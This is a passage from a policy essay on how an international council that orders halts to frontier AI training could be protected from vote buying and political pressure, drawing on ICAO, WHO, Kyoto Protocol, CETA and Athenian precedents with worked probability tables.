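In June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatar's aircraft, and Qatar complained to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). They objected that the Council had no power to hear the case. On 29 June 2018 the Council rejected their objection by 23 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions. It voted by secret ballot, although the four states had asked for a roll call, and it gave no reasons.

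The four states appealed to the International Court of Justice (ICJ). They objected to the secret ballot and argued that a body acting as a judge has to deliberate and give its reasons. Qatar answered that the rules allowed a secret ballot, and that the lack of open deliberation and the lack of reasons were "natural consequences" of it. The ICJ (2020) rejected the appeal. It held that the Council had decided an objective question of law correctly, and that the Council's procedure had not fundamentally prejudiced the requirements of a just procedure. But it added that it could better review future decisions if the Council stated its reasons of law and fact.

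A decision on a halt finding would need reasons more than the Qatar decision did. Judges could check the Council's result without knowing its reasons because they can answer a legal question themselves, but they could not test an AI system. If a council cancelled a halt finding in secret and without explanation, a court would have nothing to review, and a sold vote would look the same as one cast out of honest doubt about the tests.

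The Council gave reasons for its next major ruling. On 12 May 2025 it decided that Russia had broken international air law when Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 was shot down over Ukraine in 2014. ICAO (2025) called this its first decision on the merits of a dispute between states. A large majority of members supported it, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025). The written decision followed on 30 June.

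*Can an aggressor invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (Pezzano, 2026) quotes a paragraph in which the Council explains how the ban on attacking civil aircraft applies in war. Russia appealed to the ICJ in September 2025. According to Greater Kashmir, Russia argues that the convention does not cover armed conflict and alleges "fatal procedural violations". The judges can now examine the Council's reading of the convention, regardless of which members voted for it.

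So a council can give collective reasons without identifying its voters, and Qatar's claim that secrecy excludes reasons was too strong. But members who debate the wording reveal their positions. Staff could avoid this by drafting two statements before the vote, one affirming the halt finding and one rejecting it, each with its supporting evidence. Members would then choose between them by secret ballot. A vote buyer could still win, but the council would have to publish the technical argument it had accepted, and other experts could challenge it.

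### Why secrecy works better against two buyers than one

In *On the buyability of voting bodies*, Morgan and Várdy (2011) treat the secret ballot as a rule that makes buyers pay for outcomes instead of votes. They find it an effective defence when buyers compete, but much less effective against a single buyer.

A simplified example with the council of 40 suggests why. A true halt finding needs 27 votes and 30 members would affirm it, so a buyer must get four of them to withhold their votes. Suppose a rival government can see what the buyer has offered and will spend up to 100 to make the finding stand. Suppose also that members take the better offer, but vote honestly when they gain the same either way.

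Under an open ballot, a buyer that pays only four members has to offer each of them 100, or 400 in total, because the rival can rescue the finding by winning back any one of them. If the buyer pays all 30, the rival has to win back 27. The buyer can then offer each member about 3.70, for a total of about 111.

A secret ballot defeats this plan because the buyer can make payment depend only on whether the finding fails. If it promises all 30 members money on that condition, each can expect the finding to fail and the money to arrive however it votes, so it may as well vote honestly. If enough members think this way, the finding passes. The bribes work only if exactly four members withhold their votes, because each of them then knows that the result depends on its vote. But the rival has to win back only one of those four, so the buyer's cost returns to 400.

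A buyer without a rival doesn't need to bribe extra members. It can pay four members enough to make up for a missed halt, and paying them when the finding fails works as well as paying them for votes it can see. Secrecy therefore protects a council from pivotal bribes but does little against ordinary ones. If the United States and China both want a finding to fail, there may be no rich rival.

Threats can depend on the outcome too. A host state could warn every member that it will cut aid if the finding stands, and it would not need to know who voted for the finding. This threat is less believable than one aimed at a single government, since the host state would have to punish its friends as well. But a secret ballot would not protect a small state from it.

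Morgan and Várdy find that buyers gain most when they can tie payments to both individual votes and vote shares. The first buyer can then cancel out its competitors and win for almost the same price as if it had none. An open ballot with a published count makes such deals possible.

Even with a secret ballot, a buyer can learn something from a published count. If 26 members are certain to affirm the finding and the buyer has paid the other four supporters not to, a total of 26 means that all four kept their word. A total of 28 means that two of them broke it, but the buyer can't tell which two. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Vote Buying* makes the same point about elections in small districts and suggests that officials publish results only for larger areas. A council has no larger area to report, so it would have to announce only whether the finding passed. The public could not then distinguish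 a unanimous result from a one-vote margin, which might justify a second test.

### Paying members to stay away

A buyer that cannot see how a member votes can still see whether it attends. *Negative Vote Buying and the Secret Ballot* (Morgan and Vardy, 2012) finds that paying members to abstain is possible under an open ballot but is never the buyer's best strategy. Under a secret ballot, the best strategy is to pay lukewarm supporters to attend and lukewarm opponents to stay home.

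Under a secret ballot, a buyer can still pay supporters to turn up and opponents to stay at home, because attendance is easy to check. Supporters who turn up will vote the buyer's way without further payment, and opponents who stay at home cannot vote against the buyer. Lukewarm voters in both groups are the cheapest to bribe because they care least about the result. Under an open ballot, paying an opponent to switch sides is a better use of money, since it takes a vote from the other side and adds one to the buyer's. Morgan and Vardy find that secrecy can even increase vote buying, with more voters acting against their own preferences, and that it may make an election cheaper to buy.

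The Global Anticorruption Blog reports that direct vote buying fell sharply in New York after the state introduced the secret ballot in the late nineteenth century. Party workers began paying voters they suspected of supporting the other side to stay at home.

This weakness is serious for a halt council that needs a fixed number of votes, because every absence counts against a finding. The buyer can pay four supporters of a true finding to miss the meeting and can see whether they stayed away, so the secret ballot does not protect against this kind of bribe.

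The simplest reply is to make attendance compulsory. If all 40 members must cast a ballot that includes an "abstain" option, a paid abstention looks the same as any other vote, and the buyer again has to trust the seller. Global Anticorruption Blog suggests compulsory voting for similar reasons. The treaty would need a penalty that a paid government would be unwilling to accept, such as losing its seat. It should also cover travel costs from the common budget and never take away a vote over unpaid dues, so that no government could buy attendance the way Sea Shepherd says Japan did.

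Another reply is to leave abstentions and absences out of the count, as CITES does. Under the two-thirds rule, the buyer then has to keep 11 supporters away instead of four. But a buyer could then also get a false halt by paying members to stay away. If ten members support a false finding and 30 oppose it, keeping 25 opponents away leaves ten votes to five, which is exactly two-thirds. Requiring at least 30 members to attend would prevent that, but a buyer who wanted a missed halt could then stop the meeting by keeping 11 members away.

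Secret ballots work better when a finding stands unless 30 members vote to overturn it. Absences then cannot cancel a true finding, and the buyer has to trust 20 supporters to vote against their own judgement in secret. A false finding would still be cheap to protect, since keeping one opponent at home could be enough, but with compulsory attendance the buyer at least could not check that it got what it paid for.

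Morgan and Várdy find that a larger council is harder to buy when there is one buyer, but can be easier to buy when buyers compete. Open membership also encourages recruitment, as the whaling commission shows. Japan's critics accused it of bringing in friendly states, and The Independent reports that the anti-whaling governments had hoped to recruit Slovenia, Croatia and Israel. A fixed number of seats would prevent such recruitment, though buyers could still try to influence who filled them.

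### Keeping a vote secret from a powerful state

A secret ballot protects only voters who believe it is secret. *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy* reports experimental evidence that, under certain conditions, merely offering voters goods can make them doubt that their ballots are secret. The offer suggests that the buyer can check how they voted, and voters who believe this are more likely to vote as the buyer wants.

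The study concerns ordinary voters, but governments would have better reasons to doubt that their ballots were secret. The states most likely to buy votes on a halt finding have some of the world's most capable intelligence services. An official in a small foreign ministry might assume that Washington or Beijing would learn how the country voted, and so vote as if the ballot were public. Paper ballots would be slower than electronic voting but safer. They would not protect the instructions a government sends its delegate before the meeting, however, and a buyer who can read those has little need to see the ballot.

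Members can also give up secrecy voluntarily. When CITES made secret ballots easier to call in 1994, Australia, the United States and Zimbabwe said they would always make their own votes public. In a halt council, such announcements would reassure citizens a little but put pressure on every member that stayed silent. A host state could ask its allies to announce their votes in advance and treat silence as disloyalty. The treaty could forbid announcements, though governments that answer to a parliament would find that hard to accept.

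## Experts in place of governments

A government that votes against a powerful state puts its loans, trade and military protection at risk, and a secret ballot does not make it less dependent on them. An individual expert has no aid budget to lose. Two international bodies have relied on experts for technical judgements but given them very different powers. At the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, experts advise and one official decides. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited developed countries' greenhouse gas emissions, ten experts themselves decided whether a state had broken the rules.

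Buying votes is also legally riskier when the voters are experts, because secretly paying an individual is bribery, while lending to a government for its vote is not. A careful buyer would so use favours that are harder to recognise as bribes, such as a research grant or a promised job.

### Mpox and a committee that only advises

WHO's Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern", the nearest thing in health to a halt finding. The International Health Regulations, which have 197 parties, define it as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The Director-General seeks advice from an emergency committee and picks its members from a roster. Each state can have one expert on the roster, according to WHO's *Information regarding the amendments to the International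 Health Regulations (2005)* (2025), and the committee should include a nominee of a state where the outbreak is happening. The committee's advice is one of five things the regulations list for the Director-General to weigh.

In 2022 mpox, then called monkeypox, spread to dozens of countries that had never reported it. WHO's emergency committee first met on 23 June, when WHO knew of 3,040 cases in 47 countries. Eleven members thought this was not an emergency, three thought it was, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, accepted the majority's view. Four weeks later there were more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries. The committee met again for seven hours and split nine to six against declaring an emergency. Two days later, on 23 July, Tedros declared one anyway.

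At a press conference (WHO, 2022), Director-General Tedros explained why he had declared an emergency without the committee's recommendation. He said the committee does not vote, because a vote would amount to a decision and the committee only gives advice. Instead, its members go round the table to see where opinion lies. He described himself as a "tie-breaker", although the members had split nine to six. Mike Ryan, who ran WHO's emergencies programme, argued that Tedros had not gone against the committee, because it had reached no consensus. Ryan agreed with a journalist that no Director-General had declared an emergency without the committee's recommendation since the current regulations were written in 2005.

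The committee's report, published by WHO (2022), gives each side's reasons without naming anyone. Supporters of a declaration argued that the outbreak met all three parts of the definition. Opponents had some evidence on their side, since WHO's assessment of the global risk had not changed since June, the disease seemed mild, and cases were levelling off in some countries. But several of their reasons had nothing to do with the definition. They feared that a declaration would stigmatise gay men, especially where homosexuality is a crime, and that it would alarm the public into demanding scarce vaccines. Lawrence Gostin, a specialist in global health law, thought the outbreak clearly met every criterion and called the majority's position "baffling" in a *Science* report reproduced in EATG's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency*.

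Experts on a halt panel could drift in the same way without anyone paying them. A member might believe that a system has reached the capability trigger and still vote no, because a halt would destroy jobs or hand the lead to a less careful rival. A treaty could guard against this by fixing the consequences in advance and asking the experts only whether the system has the specified capability.

Buying committee votes would have been a poor way to prevent the mpox declaration, since nine of the fifteen members already opposed one and Tedros made it anyway. The committee does give the Director-General political cover, though. Tedros followed its advice when members split eleven to three against a declaration but not when they split nine to six, so a buyer might gain something by widening the margin. Influencing the Director-General directly would be simpler, because he makes the decision.

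How easily a buyer could do that depends on what the official stands to lose. Governments had re-elected Tedros, unopposed, to a second term in May 2022, and the rules do not allow a third, so he had no election to worry about in July. In January 2020 he still faced re-election. The committee on the new coronavirus split about evenly on 22 and 23 January, and Tedros waited until 30 January to declare an emergency. An independent panel of inquiry concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting. Critics accused Tedros of deferring to China, which he rejected. The two cases show that the same rule can produce opposite results from a divided committee, depending on one person. They do not show that the coming election made him cautious, because the virus had barely spread outside China in January 2020.

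One person can decide faster than a committee. In May 2026 an Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus, for which no vaccine exists, spread from the Democratic Republic of the Congo to Uganda. Tedros consulted the two countries' health ministers and declared an emergency on a Sunday, before any committee had met. He was the first Director-General to do so, according to WHO (2026). The committee met that Tuesday and agreed with him. A halt treaty could likewise let an official's finding take effect at once and have experts review it within days. A buyer would have little time to reach the official before the finding, but a few days to reach the reviewers.

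The affected state can argue its case to the committee, but the regulations do not let it postpone the meeting to do so, which rules out an adjournment like the one that stopped the shipping framework. If the state and the Director-General still disagree after 48 hours, the matter goes to the committee and the Director-General decides.

### A higher alarm that eleven states refused

After COVID-19, governments renegotiated the regulations. The United States began in January 2022 by proposing a long list of amendments, and other governments proposed hundreds more. In June 2024, governments adopted a much shorter set by consensus, and it took effect on 19 September 2025.

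The main change is a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". It applies to an infectious disease that has spread widely among states, is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, is causing serious social or economic disruption, and needs a coordinated response from whole governments. A high risk of the first three conditions is enough. Governments rejected a proposal for a lower "early action alert". They also set up a committee of all the parties to follow how the regulations work in practice, which can only consult and assist, not punish. The Director-General still makes the final decision, and declares a pandemic emergency by the same procedure as an ordinary one.

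Amendments to the International Health Regulations bind every party that does not reject them within a set period. A rejection frees only the state that makes it, whereas at the International Maritime Organization enough objections stop an amendment for everybody. Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven of them needed their parliaments' approval first and intended to withdraw the rejection once they had it. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have had political reasons, mostly a belief that the regulations intrude on their sovereignty.

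The United States rejected the WHO's pandemic changes to global health rules in July 2025, shortly before the deadline (Aboulenein, 2025, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*). WHO's head replied that the rejection was based on inaccuracies, and Gostin, who helped to draft the regulations, said they had no effect on American sovereignty (Health Policy Watch, 2025, *US Rejection of International Rules on Health Threats Is Based on Inaccuracies*).

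A declaration has mild consequences. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which the regulations define as non-binding advice, so governments can ignore them. This is probably why nearly every state accepts one official having so much discretion. It also makes the four political rejections more worrying for a halt treaty, because those governments resisted a stronger warning that would have obliged them to do little. For states that join the separate Pandemic Agreement, however, the same declaration will trigger legal duties. As more depends on the Director-General's decision, more states will have a reason to influence it.

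### Ten experts who could penalise a state

The Kyoto Protocol let its experts make the decision themselves. The enforcement branch of its Compliance Committee had ten members, who served as individuals and not as delegates. Each of the UN's five regional groups supplied one member, the small island states supplied one, and developed and developing countries supplied two more each, for a total of four experts from developed countries and six from developing ones. Every member had an alternate, so a buyer could not easily stop a decision by keeping a member away. Governments elected the first members at the end of 2005, and the committee's branches first met in March 2006, according to the UNFCCC secretariat.

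Under the compliance procedures in UNFCCC (2005), members first tried for consensus. If that failed, a decision needed three-quarters of those voting. Enforcement branch decisions also needed a majority of the members from developed countries and a majority of those from developing countries.

With all ten voting, a finding of breach therefore took eight votes, and three votes against would block it. Under the double majority, two votes against were enough if both came from the four developed-country experts, because an even split in that group was not a majority. The finding then failed despite eight votes in favor. Abstaining would not have worked, because the rule counted only the votes cast, so a buyer had to find two of these experts willing to vote against the finding.

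The rule worked differently for a false finding. Even if all six developing-country experts had wanted to punish an innocent state, they would have needed two developed-country votes to reach eight and a third to win a majority of the developed-country group, making nine votes out of ten. A halt panel with one group of experts from host states and their allies, and another from everywhere else, would give Washington and Beijing similar protection against a false halt, but it would also let two experts cause a missed halt.

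In a briefing on the 2001 talks, Climate Action Network (2021), a coalition of environmental groups, explains that members of the Umbrella Group, a bloc of developed countries outside the EU, wanted a majority on the enforcement branch because only developed countries would come before it. They lost to the developing countries' demand for regional balance, and some of them then became more reluctant to accept mandatory enforcement. The Protocol required a formal amendment to make penalties legally binding, but governments never adopted one and approved the procedure by an ordinary decision instead. The panel's composition was not the only reason penalties were left non-binding, but the states that stood to be judged bargained over both who would judge them and how binding the verdict would be, and some of them conceded less on the second point after losing the first.

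No state has ever risked accusing another under the chemical weapons convention. Under the Kyoto Protocol, separate teams of experts reviewed every developed country's emissions reports, and any problem they could not resolve went to the Compliance Committee. The enforcement branch's cases started this way, so no government had to accuse another.

The branch was willing to rule against states. Between 2008 and 2011 it found Greece, Croatia, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania in breach of the rules on reporting and accounting for emissions, and suspended each country from trading emission allowances until the country had fixed the problem. This was a real penalty for Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine, which had large surpluses to sell. In 2008 the branch also took up a complaint about Canada's emissions registry, but dropped the case once Canada got the registry working.

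A state could appeal the experts' ruling to the full meeting of the parties only if the ruling concerned its emission target and the state claimed it had been denied due process. Three-quarters of the governments voting then had to agree to override the ruling, and even that sent the case back to the branch without reversing the result. If 190 governments voted, an override took 143 of them, so a buyer would have tried to buy two experts first.

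Croatia made the only appeal. In 2006 governments had given it a larger emissions allowance in a decision under the parent climate convention, but the branch refused to count the extra allowance because it did not follow from the Protocol's own formula. The ruling was strict, and Croatia had reason to feel that experts had cancelled a political bargain. It withdrew the appeal in 2011, before governments had voted on it.

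### Canada leaves before the count

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its average emissions for 2008 to 2012 to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but by 2011 they were far above it. On 12 December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw, and estimated that staying in would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the period ended.

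The enforcement branch could not have ruled on Canada's target until review teams had checked the final year's emissions, well after 2012. The penalty would have been a cut in Canada's allowance for the next period equal to 1.3 times its excess emissions. That would not have mattered to Canada, which had already said it would refuse another target, so it did not need to influence any experts. The states that stayed all met their targets for the period, some by buying allowances.

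A halt treaty would face the same threat of exit, but with different timing. Kyoto measured compliance over five years and judged it later, so a state could withdraw on a year's notice before it was judged. A halt finding takes effect as soon as the panel makes it. If withdrawal took a year and the obligation to halt continued until then, a state that gave notice on the day of the finding would still have to stop training for twelve months. It might ignore that obligation, but it would then be in open breach, which Canada never was. The treaty could also keep existing findings in force for a state that leaves, as long as the other members were prepared to enforce them.

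### How influence reaches an expert

Treaties that rely on individuals usually protect their jobs, pay and legal position to make them independent. Each measure blocks one form of pressure but leaves another possible.

| Protection | Pressure it removes | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| One long term with no reappointment | The threat of losing a second term | The choice of whom to nominate |
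| A salary from the body | Dependence on a home government's pay | Threats to the body's own budget |
| Immunity for official acts | Lawsuits and prosecutions over a vote | Sanctions abroad, or trouble for relatives at home |
| Limits on later jobs | The promise of a well-paid post | Favours to friends and institutions, and fewer willing candidates |

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body illustrates the case for a single term. Its members served four years and could serve four more if every government agreed. In 2016, a year before it began to block all new appointments, the United States refused a second term to Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member, citing rulings he had joined. The other members of the Appellate Body then knew that an unwelcome ruling could prevent reappointment. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights replaced its judges' renewable six-year terms with a single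 nine-year term.

An official whom governments can dismiss is in the same position. José Bustani was the first Director-General of the organisation that runs the chemical weapons convention, and governments re-elected him unanimously in 2000. In April 2002 the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the organisation's budget, persuaded member governments to remove him. It accused him of mismanagement, but Bustani said the real reason was that he had tried to bring Iraq into the convention shortly before the war. The vote was 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. Dismissal required two-thirds of the votes cast, so 18 of the abstaining governments could have saved him by voting no. An international labour tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get the job back.

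The convention makes it very hard to vote down an inspection, but its member states dismissed the head of the inspectors with the votes of half of those present. A halt treaty that lets one official issue findings should therefore make that official at least as hard to remove as a finding is to overturn. The treaty could also allow dismissal only when independent judges confirm serious misconduct, though that would also protect a bad official.

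Immunity stops courts from punishing an expert for a vote, but a powerful state can still do so through its financial system. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on several judges of the International Criminal Court over cases involving American and Israeli nationals. That year it also threatened officials personally over the shipping framework. A scientist with a mortgage may be easier to intimidate this way than a foreign ministry. Publishing the panel's decision and reasons but not individual votes would help, since the sanctioning state would have to guess whom to punish or punish every member.

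Courts are the easiest place to study whether experts side with the governments that nominated them, because judges sign their votes. In 2005 the legal scholars Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found that judges on the International Court of Justice voted for their home state in about 90 per cent of cases involving it. In other cases, judges tended to favour states that resembled their own in wealth, culture or political system. By contrast, in 2008 the political scientist Erik Voeten found no sign that judges on the European Court of Human Rights systematically voted along cultural or geopolitical lines. He did find some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to favour their own government when it was the defendant.

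These findings are about judges, who interpret law, and a test result may leave less room for sympathy. The findings also cannot distinguish pressure from selection, because a government doesn't need to pressure a judge it nominated who already agreed with it. Longer terms and higher salaries don't correct for that. Outsiders cannot run the same test on WHO's emergency committees, because members must keep their discussions confidential. WHO does ask each member about conflicts of interest, and it found none before the mpox meeting in July 2022.

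Few people can judge whether testers drew out everything a frontier AI model can do, and many of those experts work for AI developers, own shares in them or would like a job with one. Barring panel members from working for a developer for some years after they leave would remove the most obvious reward for their votes. But the field moves so quickly that a specialist might have little career left after several years away. The body would have to make up the lost earnings, probably with salaries that governments would find hard to defend at home. A shorter ban would attract better candidates but make them easier to reward.

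Funders can also influence the institution as a whole. The United States was WHO's largest contributor until it left the organisation in January 2026. A Director-General who is thinking about next year's budget can feel pressure from a large contributor without an explicit threat.

### The UN's panel on AI

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the first global expert body on AI, and it only advises. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, in the resolution that also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's job is to summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects once a year.

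The Secretary-General recommended forty members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026). The members serve in a personal capacity for three years from February 2026. Such appointments often pass without a vote, but the United States insisted on one. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports.

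The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) summarises the objections to the panel. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and said the organisation should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said this person had close links to Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank, which could be a conflict of interest.

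This method of appointment deserves copying. At the World Trade Organization, one country's refusal was enough to leave a seat empty. Here a majority of the votes cast was enough, and the United States could protest but not block the appointments. The Assembly also voted on all forty names together, so no country could block a single expert. The drawback was that Ukraine could not reject one nominee without rejecting the other thirty-nine, and it abstained on the whole list. A halt treaty could keep the single vote and have an independent committee check each candidate's finances and employers beforehand.

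Britain asked the members to agree on how they would handle disagreements and to publish the procedure. This matters because a host state that wanted to resist a finding would readily cite a split like the mpox committee's nine to six.

By September 2026 the panel had presented its first report, but Stokel-Walker writes that UN bodies know far less about advanced systems than the companies that build them. Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, argues there that only the leading developers and their home governments can slow the technology. The panel does not test systems or bind any state, so there has been little reason to buy its members. Even so, the United States opposed its creation and Ukraine contested a seat. If governments gave such a panel the power to make halt findings, they would fight much harder over each nomination, unless something like drawing members by lot made a single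 nominee less valuable.

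## Panels drawn by lot and seats that rotate

Drawing by lot means choosing decision-makers at random from a pool. On a halt council, officials could draw a small panel from the members once a finding arrived, and only the panel would vote. Someone buying votes before the draw would have to pay many members, most of whom would not be on the panel, while someone who waited would have fewer people to pay but perhaps only hours to reach them. Rotation also shares a few seats among many states, but it follows a timetable, so a buyer knows in advance whom to approach.

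### Jurors who learned their court that morning

Athens staffed its courts by lot in the fourth century BC. Each year 6,000 citizens over thirty swore the jurors' oath, and those who wanted to serve on a given day arrived early with a ticket bearing their name. According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, which Aristotle or one of his students wrote in about the 320s BC, officials slotted the tickets into rows on an allotment machine and released black and white cubes one at a time. A white cube put a row of jurors on duty, and a black one sent a row home. Each juror on duty then drew a token with a court's letter on it and took a staff in that court's colour, which admitted him only to that court.

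According to one account, drawing jurors by lot in ancient Athens stopped anyone from packing a court with jurors of his choice. A private case went before at least 201 jurors and a public one usually before 501. They heard the speeches and voted by secret ballot on the same day, without discussion. To buy a verdict, a litigant had to find hundreds of people between the draw and the vote.

An older and more hostile pamphlet, also called the *Constitution of the Athenians* and once attributed to Xenophon, conceded that small courts would be easier to bribe. The later work of that name identifies Anytus, a general who afterwards helped prosecute Socrates, as the first man to bribe a court. He was tried in about 409 BC for losing the fortress of Pylos and was acquitted. Jurors then seem to have sat in the same court all year, so a buyer could find out who they were. Historians often connect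 the daily draw, which Athens introduced over the following decades, with scandals like this one.

The draw did not end accusations of bribery. In about 345 BC the orator Aeschines told a jury about prosecutions for bribing the courts and the assembly. Nobody can say how common bribery was before or after the draw was introduced, so Athens is better evidence that citizens feared bribery than that the draw reduced it.

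### Nine members out of forty

In the council of 40, 30 members would affirm a true finding and ten would refuse without a bribe. Suppose a buyer bribes four of the 30, bringing the refusals to 14. The finding would fail under a two-thirds rule, which requires 27 votes, but it would pass by 26 to 14 under a simple majority, which requires 21. Now suppose officials draw nine members by lot, five of whom must affirm. The buyer blocks the finding if the draw includes at least five of the 14.

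C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(40, 9) = 273,438,880 possible panels. A panel with exactly k of the buyer's 14 members has 9 − k of the other 26, so there are C(14, k) × C(26, 9 − k) such panels.

| Buyer's members on the panel | Calculation | Number of panels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,002 × 14,950 | 29,929,900 |
| 6 | 3,003 × 2,600 | 7,807,800 |
| 7 | 3,432 × 325 | 1,115,400 |
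| 8 | 3,003 × 26 | 78,078 |
| 9 | 2,002 × 1 | 2,002 |
| 5 or more | | 38,933,180 |

Dividing 38,933,180 by 273,438,880 gives 0.142, so the buyer blocks the finding in about 14 per cent of draws.

Under simple majority rule, the draw makes things worse when the buyer can afford only four bribes, because the whole council would certainly have affirmed the finding. The draw helps against a richer buyer. The next table assumes that the buyer pays before the draw.

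| Members bribed | Members who refuse to affirm | Whole council, 21 votes needed | Panel of nine, five votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Finding passes | Blocked in 3% of draws |
| 4 | 14 | Finding passes | Blocked in 14% of draws |
| 10 | 20 | Finding blocked | Blocked in 50% of draws |
| 17 | 27 | Finding blocked | Blocked in 90% of draws |
| 26 | 36 | Finding blocked | Always blocked |

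A buyer who bribes ten members is certain to win a vote of the whole council but has only an even chance of winning a vote of the panel. To be certain of winning the panel vote, the buyer has to bribe 26 members. A host state protecting its AI industry could probably afford to bribe ten small governments, so the lower rows of the table matter more than the upper ones.

The top row shows a problem for legitimacy. In about 3 per cent of draws, a true finding fails without any bribery because five of the ten sceptics are drawn onto the same panel. If ten members would instead affirm an untrue finding, a panel would cause a false halt in the same share of draws. A host state that lost this way would say that a lottery had stopped its industry.

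A larger panel makes it less likely that the draw will let the buyer block a finding. If officials drew 15 members and eight had to affirm, the buyer with 14 members would block the finding in 6 per cent of draws instead of 14 per cent. Alternatively, the council could keep the smaller panel, draw a second one whenever the first rejected a finding, and cancel the finding only if both rejected it. The buyer would then succeed in about 2 per cent of cases. But if 14 members wanted a false halt, the same rule would give them two attempts and raise their chance from 14 per cent to 26 per cent.

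### Keeping the buyer away after the draw

All these figures assume that the buyer cannot reach the panel once it exists. A typical panel of nine has seven members who would affirm a true finding and two who would not. A buyer who learns their names needs to turn only three of the seven, compared with ten members of the full council under the same majority rule. Dal Bó's pivotal bribe also works on the panel. The buyer promises to pay each of four of the seven only if that member's vote proves decisive. All four refuse to affirm, so no single vote is decisive and the buyer owes nothing.

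Keeping the panel's membership secret helps, but a government may not be able to hide that it sits on the panel if its ambassador has to fly somewhere to read test results, and the likely buyers have excellent intelligence services. A quick vote is more reliable. If officials draw the panel in the morning and it votes by evening, a buyer has only a few hours to make credible offers.

Nine members who vote soon after being drawn have little time to understand the evidence. The whole council could instead study it together for a week and draw the panel just before the vote. Better still, all 40 members could vote in secret, and officials could then draw nine ballots to count and destroy the rest. Nobody, including the voters, would learn whose ballots were counted.

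Keeping secret whose ballots counted would also defeat a cheaper kind of offer, in which the buyer promises before the draw to pay each member only if the member sits on the panel and then refuses to affirm. The buyer cannot keep this promise without knowing who sat. If the panel is known, a buyer who makes the promise to 17 supporters of a true finding has about a 90 per cent chance of blocking it, but on average only about four of the 17 will sit and collect. The draw has then cut the number of payments from ten to about four, though each member may ask for more because a vote on a small panel is more likely to be decisive. The buyer still risks exposure, since any of the 17 governments could report the offer.

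The draw also needs protection, because rigging it would cost less than any bribe. Each government could submit a sealed number, and officials could open them all in public and use the total to pick the panel. The total would be unpredictable as long as at least one government chose its number at random. Officials would have to collect every number before opening any, or a government could withhold its own after seeing the others.

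If the United States and China were both in the pool of 40, about 60 per cent of panels of nine would include neither, and fewer than 5 per cent would include both. Governments that want a veto, as the founders have in the MIRI draft, would find that hard to accept.

### The investment tribunal in the EU-Canada trade agreement

When a foreign investor sues a government, each side normally picks one arbitrator and they agree on a third. The Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) between the European Union and Canada instead sets up a standing tribunal of 15 members: five from the EU, five from Canada and five from other countries. Three members, one from each group, hear each case. The tribunal's president appoints them by rotation within 90 days of the claim, and must ensure that the composition is "random and unpredictable" and that every member gets an equal opportunity to serve.

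Choosing one member from each group limits how much one side can gain from luck. If a buyer controlled all five members of one group and the president drew any three of the 15 members, the buyer would get two or more seats in 24 per cent of draws. Under CETA's rule, it could never get more than one. But the rule does nothing against a buyer whose supporters are spread evenly across the groups. A halt council could draw a fixed number of members from host states and their allies and the rest from other states, though host states would bargain hard over those numbers.

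Requiring that everyone get an equal chance to serve makes the draw more predictable. If each of the five Canadian members has to hear one case before any hears a second, everyone knows after the fourth case which Canadian will hear the fifth. The draw for a halt panel would be fully unpredictable only if the same state could sit twice in a row while another waited for years.

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body assigned cases on almost the same principle. Its working procedures called for members to be selected by rotation, taking account of random selection and unpredictability, so a government could not choose which members judged its case. The United States still left the body with no members by blocking new appointments.

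CETA's version is still untested. Most of the agreement has applied provisionally since September 2017, but the tribunal cannot start work until every EU member state has ratified. About ten had not done so by 2025, and the French Senate voted against ratification in 2024. Once a panel sits, a case will probably last for years, so the draw can hide the judges' identities only at the beginning. After that, rules on their pay and outside work would have to protect them.

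### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

Officials could also draw panel members from the public instead of from governments, so that a buyer could not use foreign aid, the usual means of buying votes. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, have proposed a global citizens' assembly on the pace of AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) compare the race between companies and between governments to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and any of them may leave to catch a hare if they suspect that the others will leave. All the hunters prefer the stag, so they need reassurance that the others will stay more than they need force.

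Landemore and Tang argue that reassurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. But Landemore and Tang think that evaluators engaged by the companies, who judge against limits the companies wrote, cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They want an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments.

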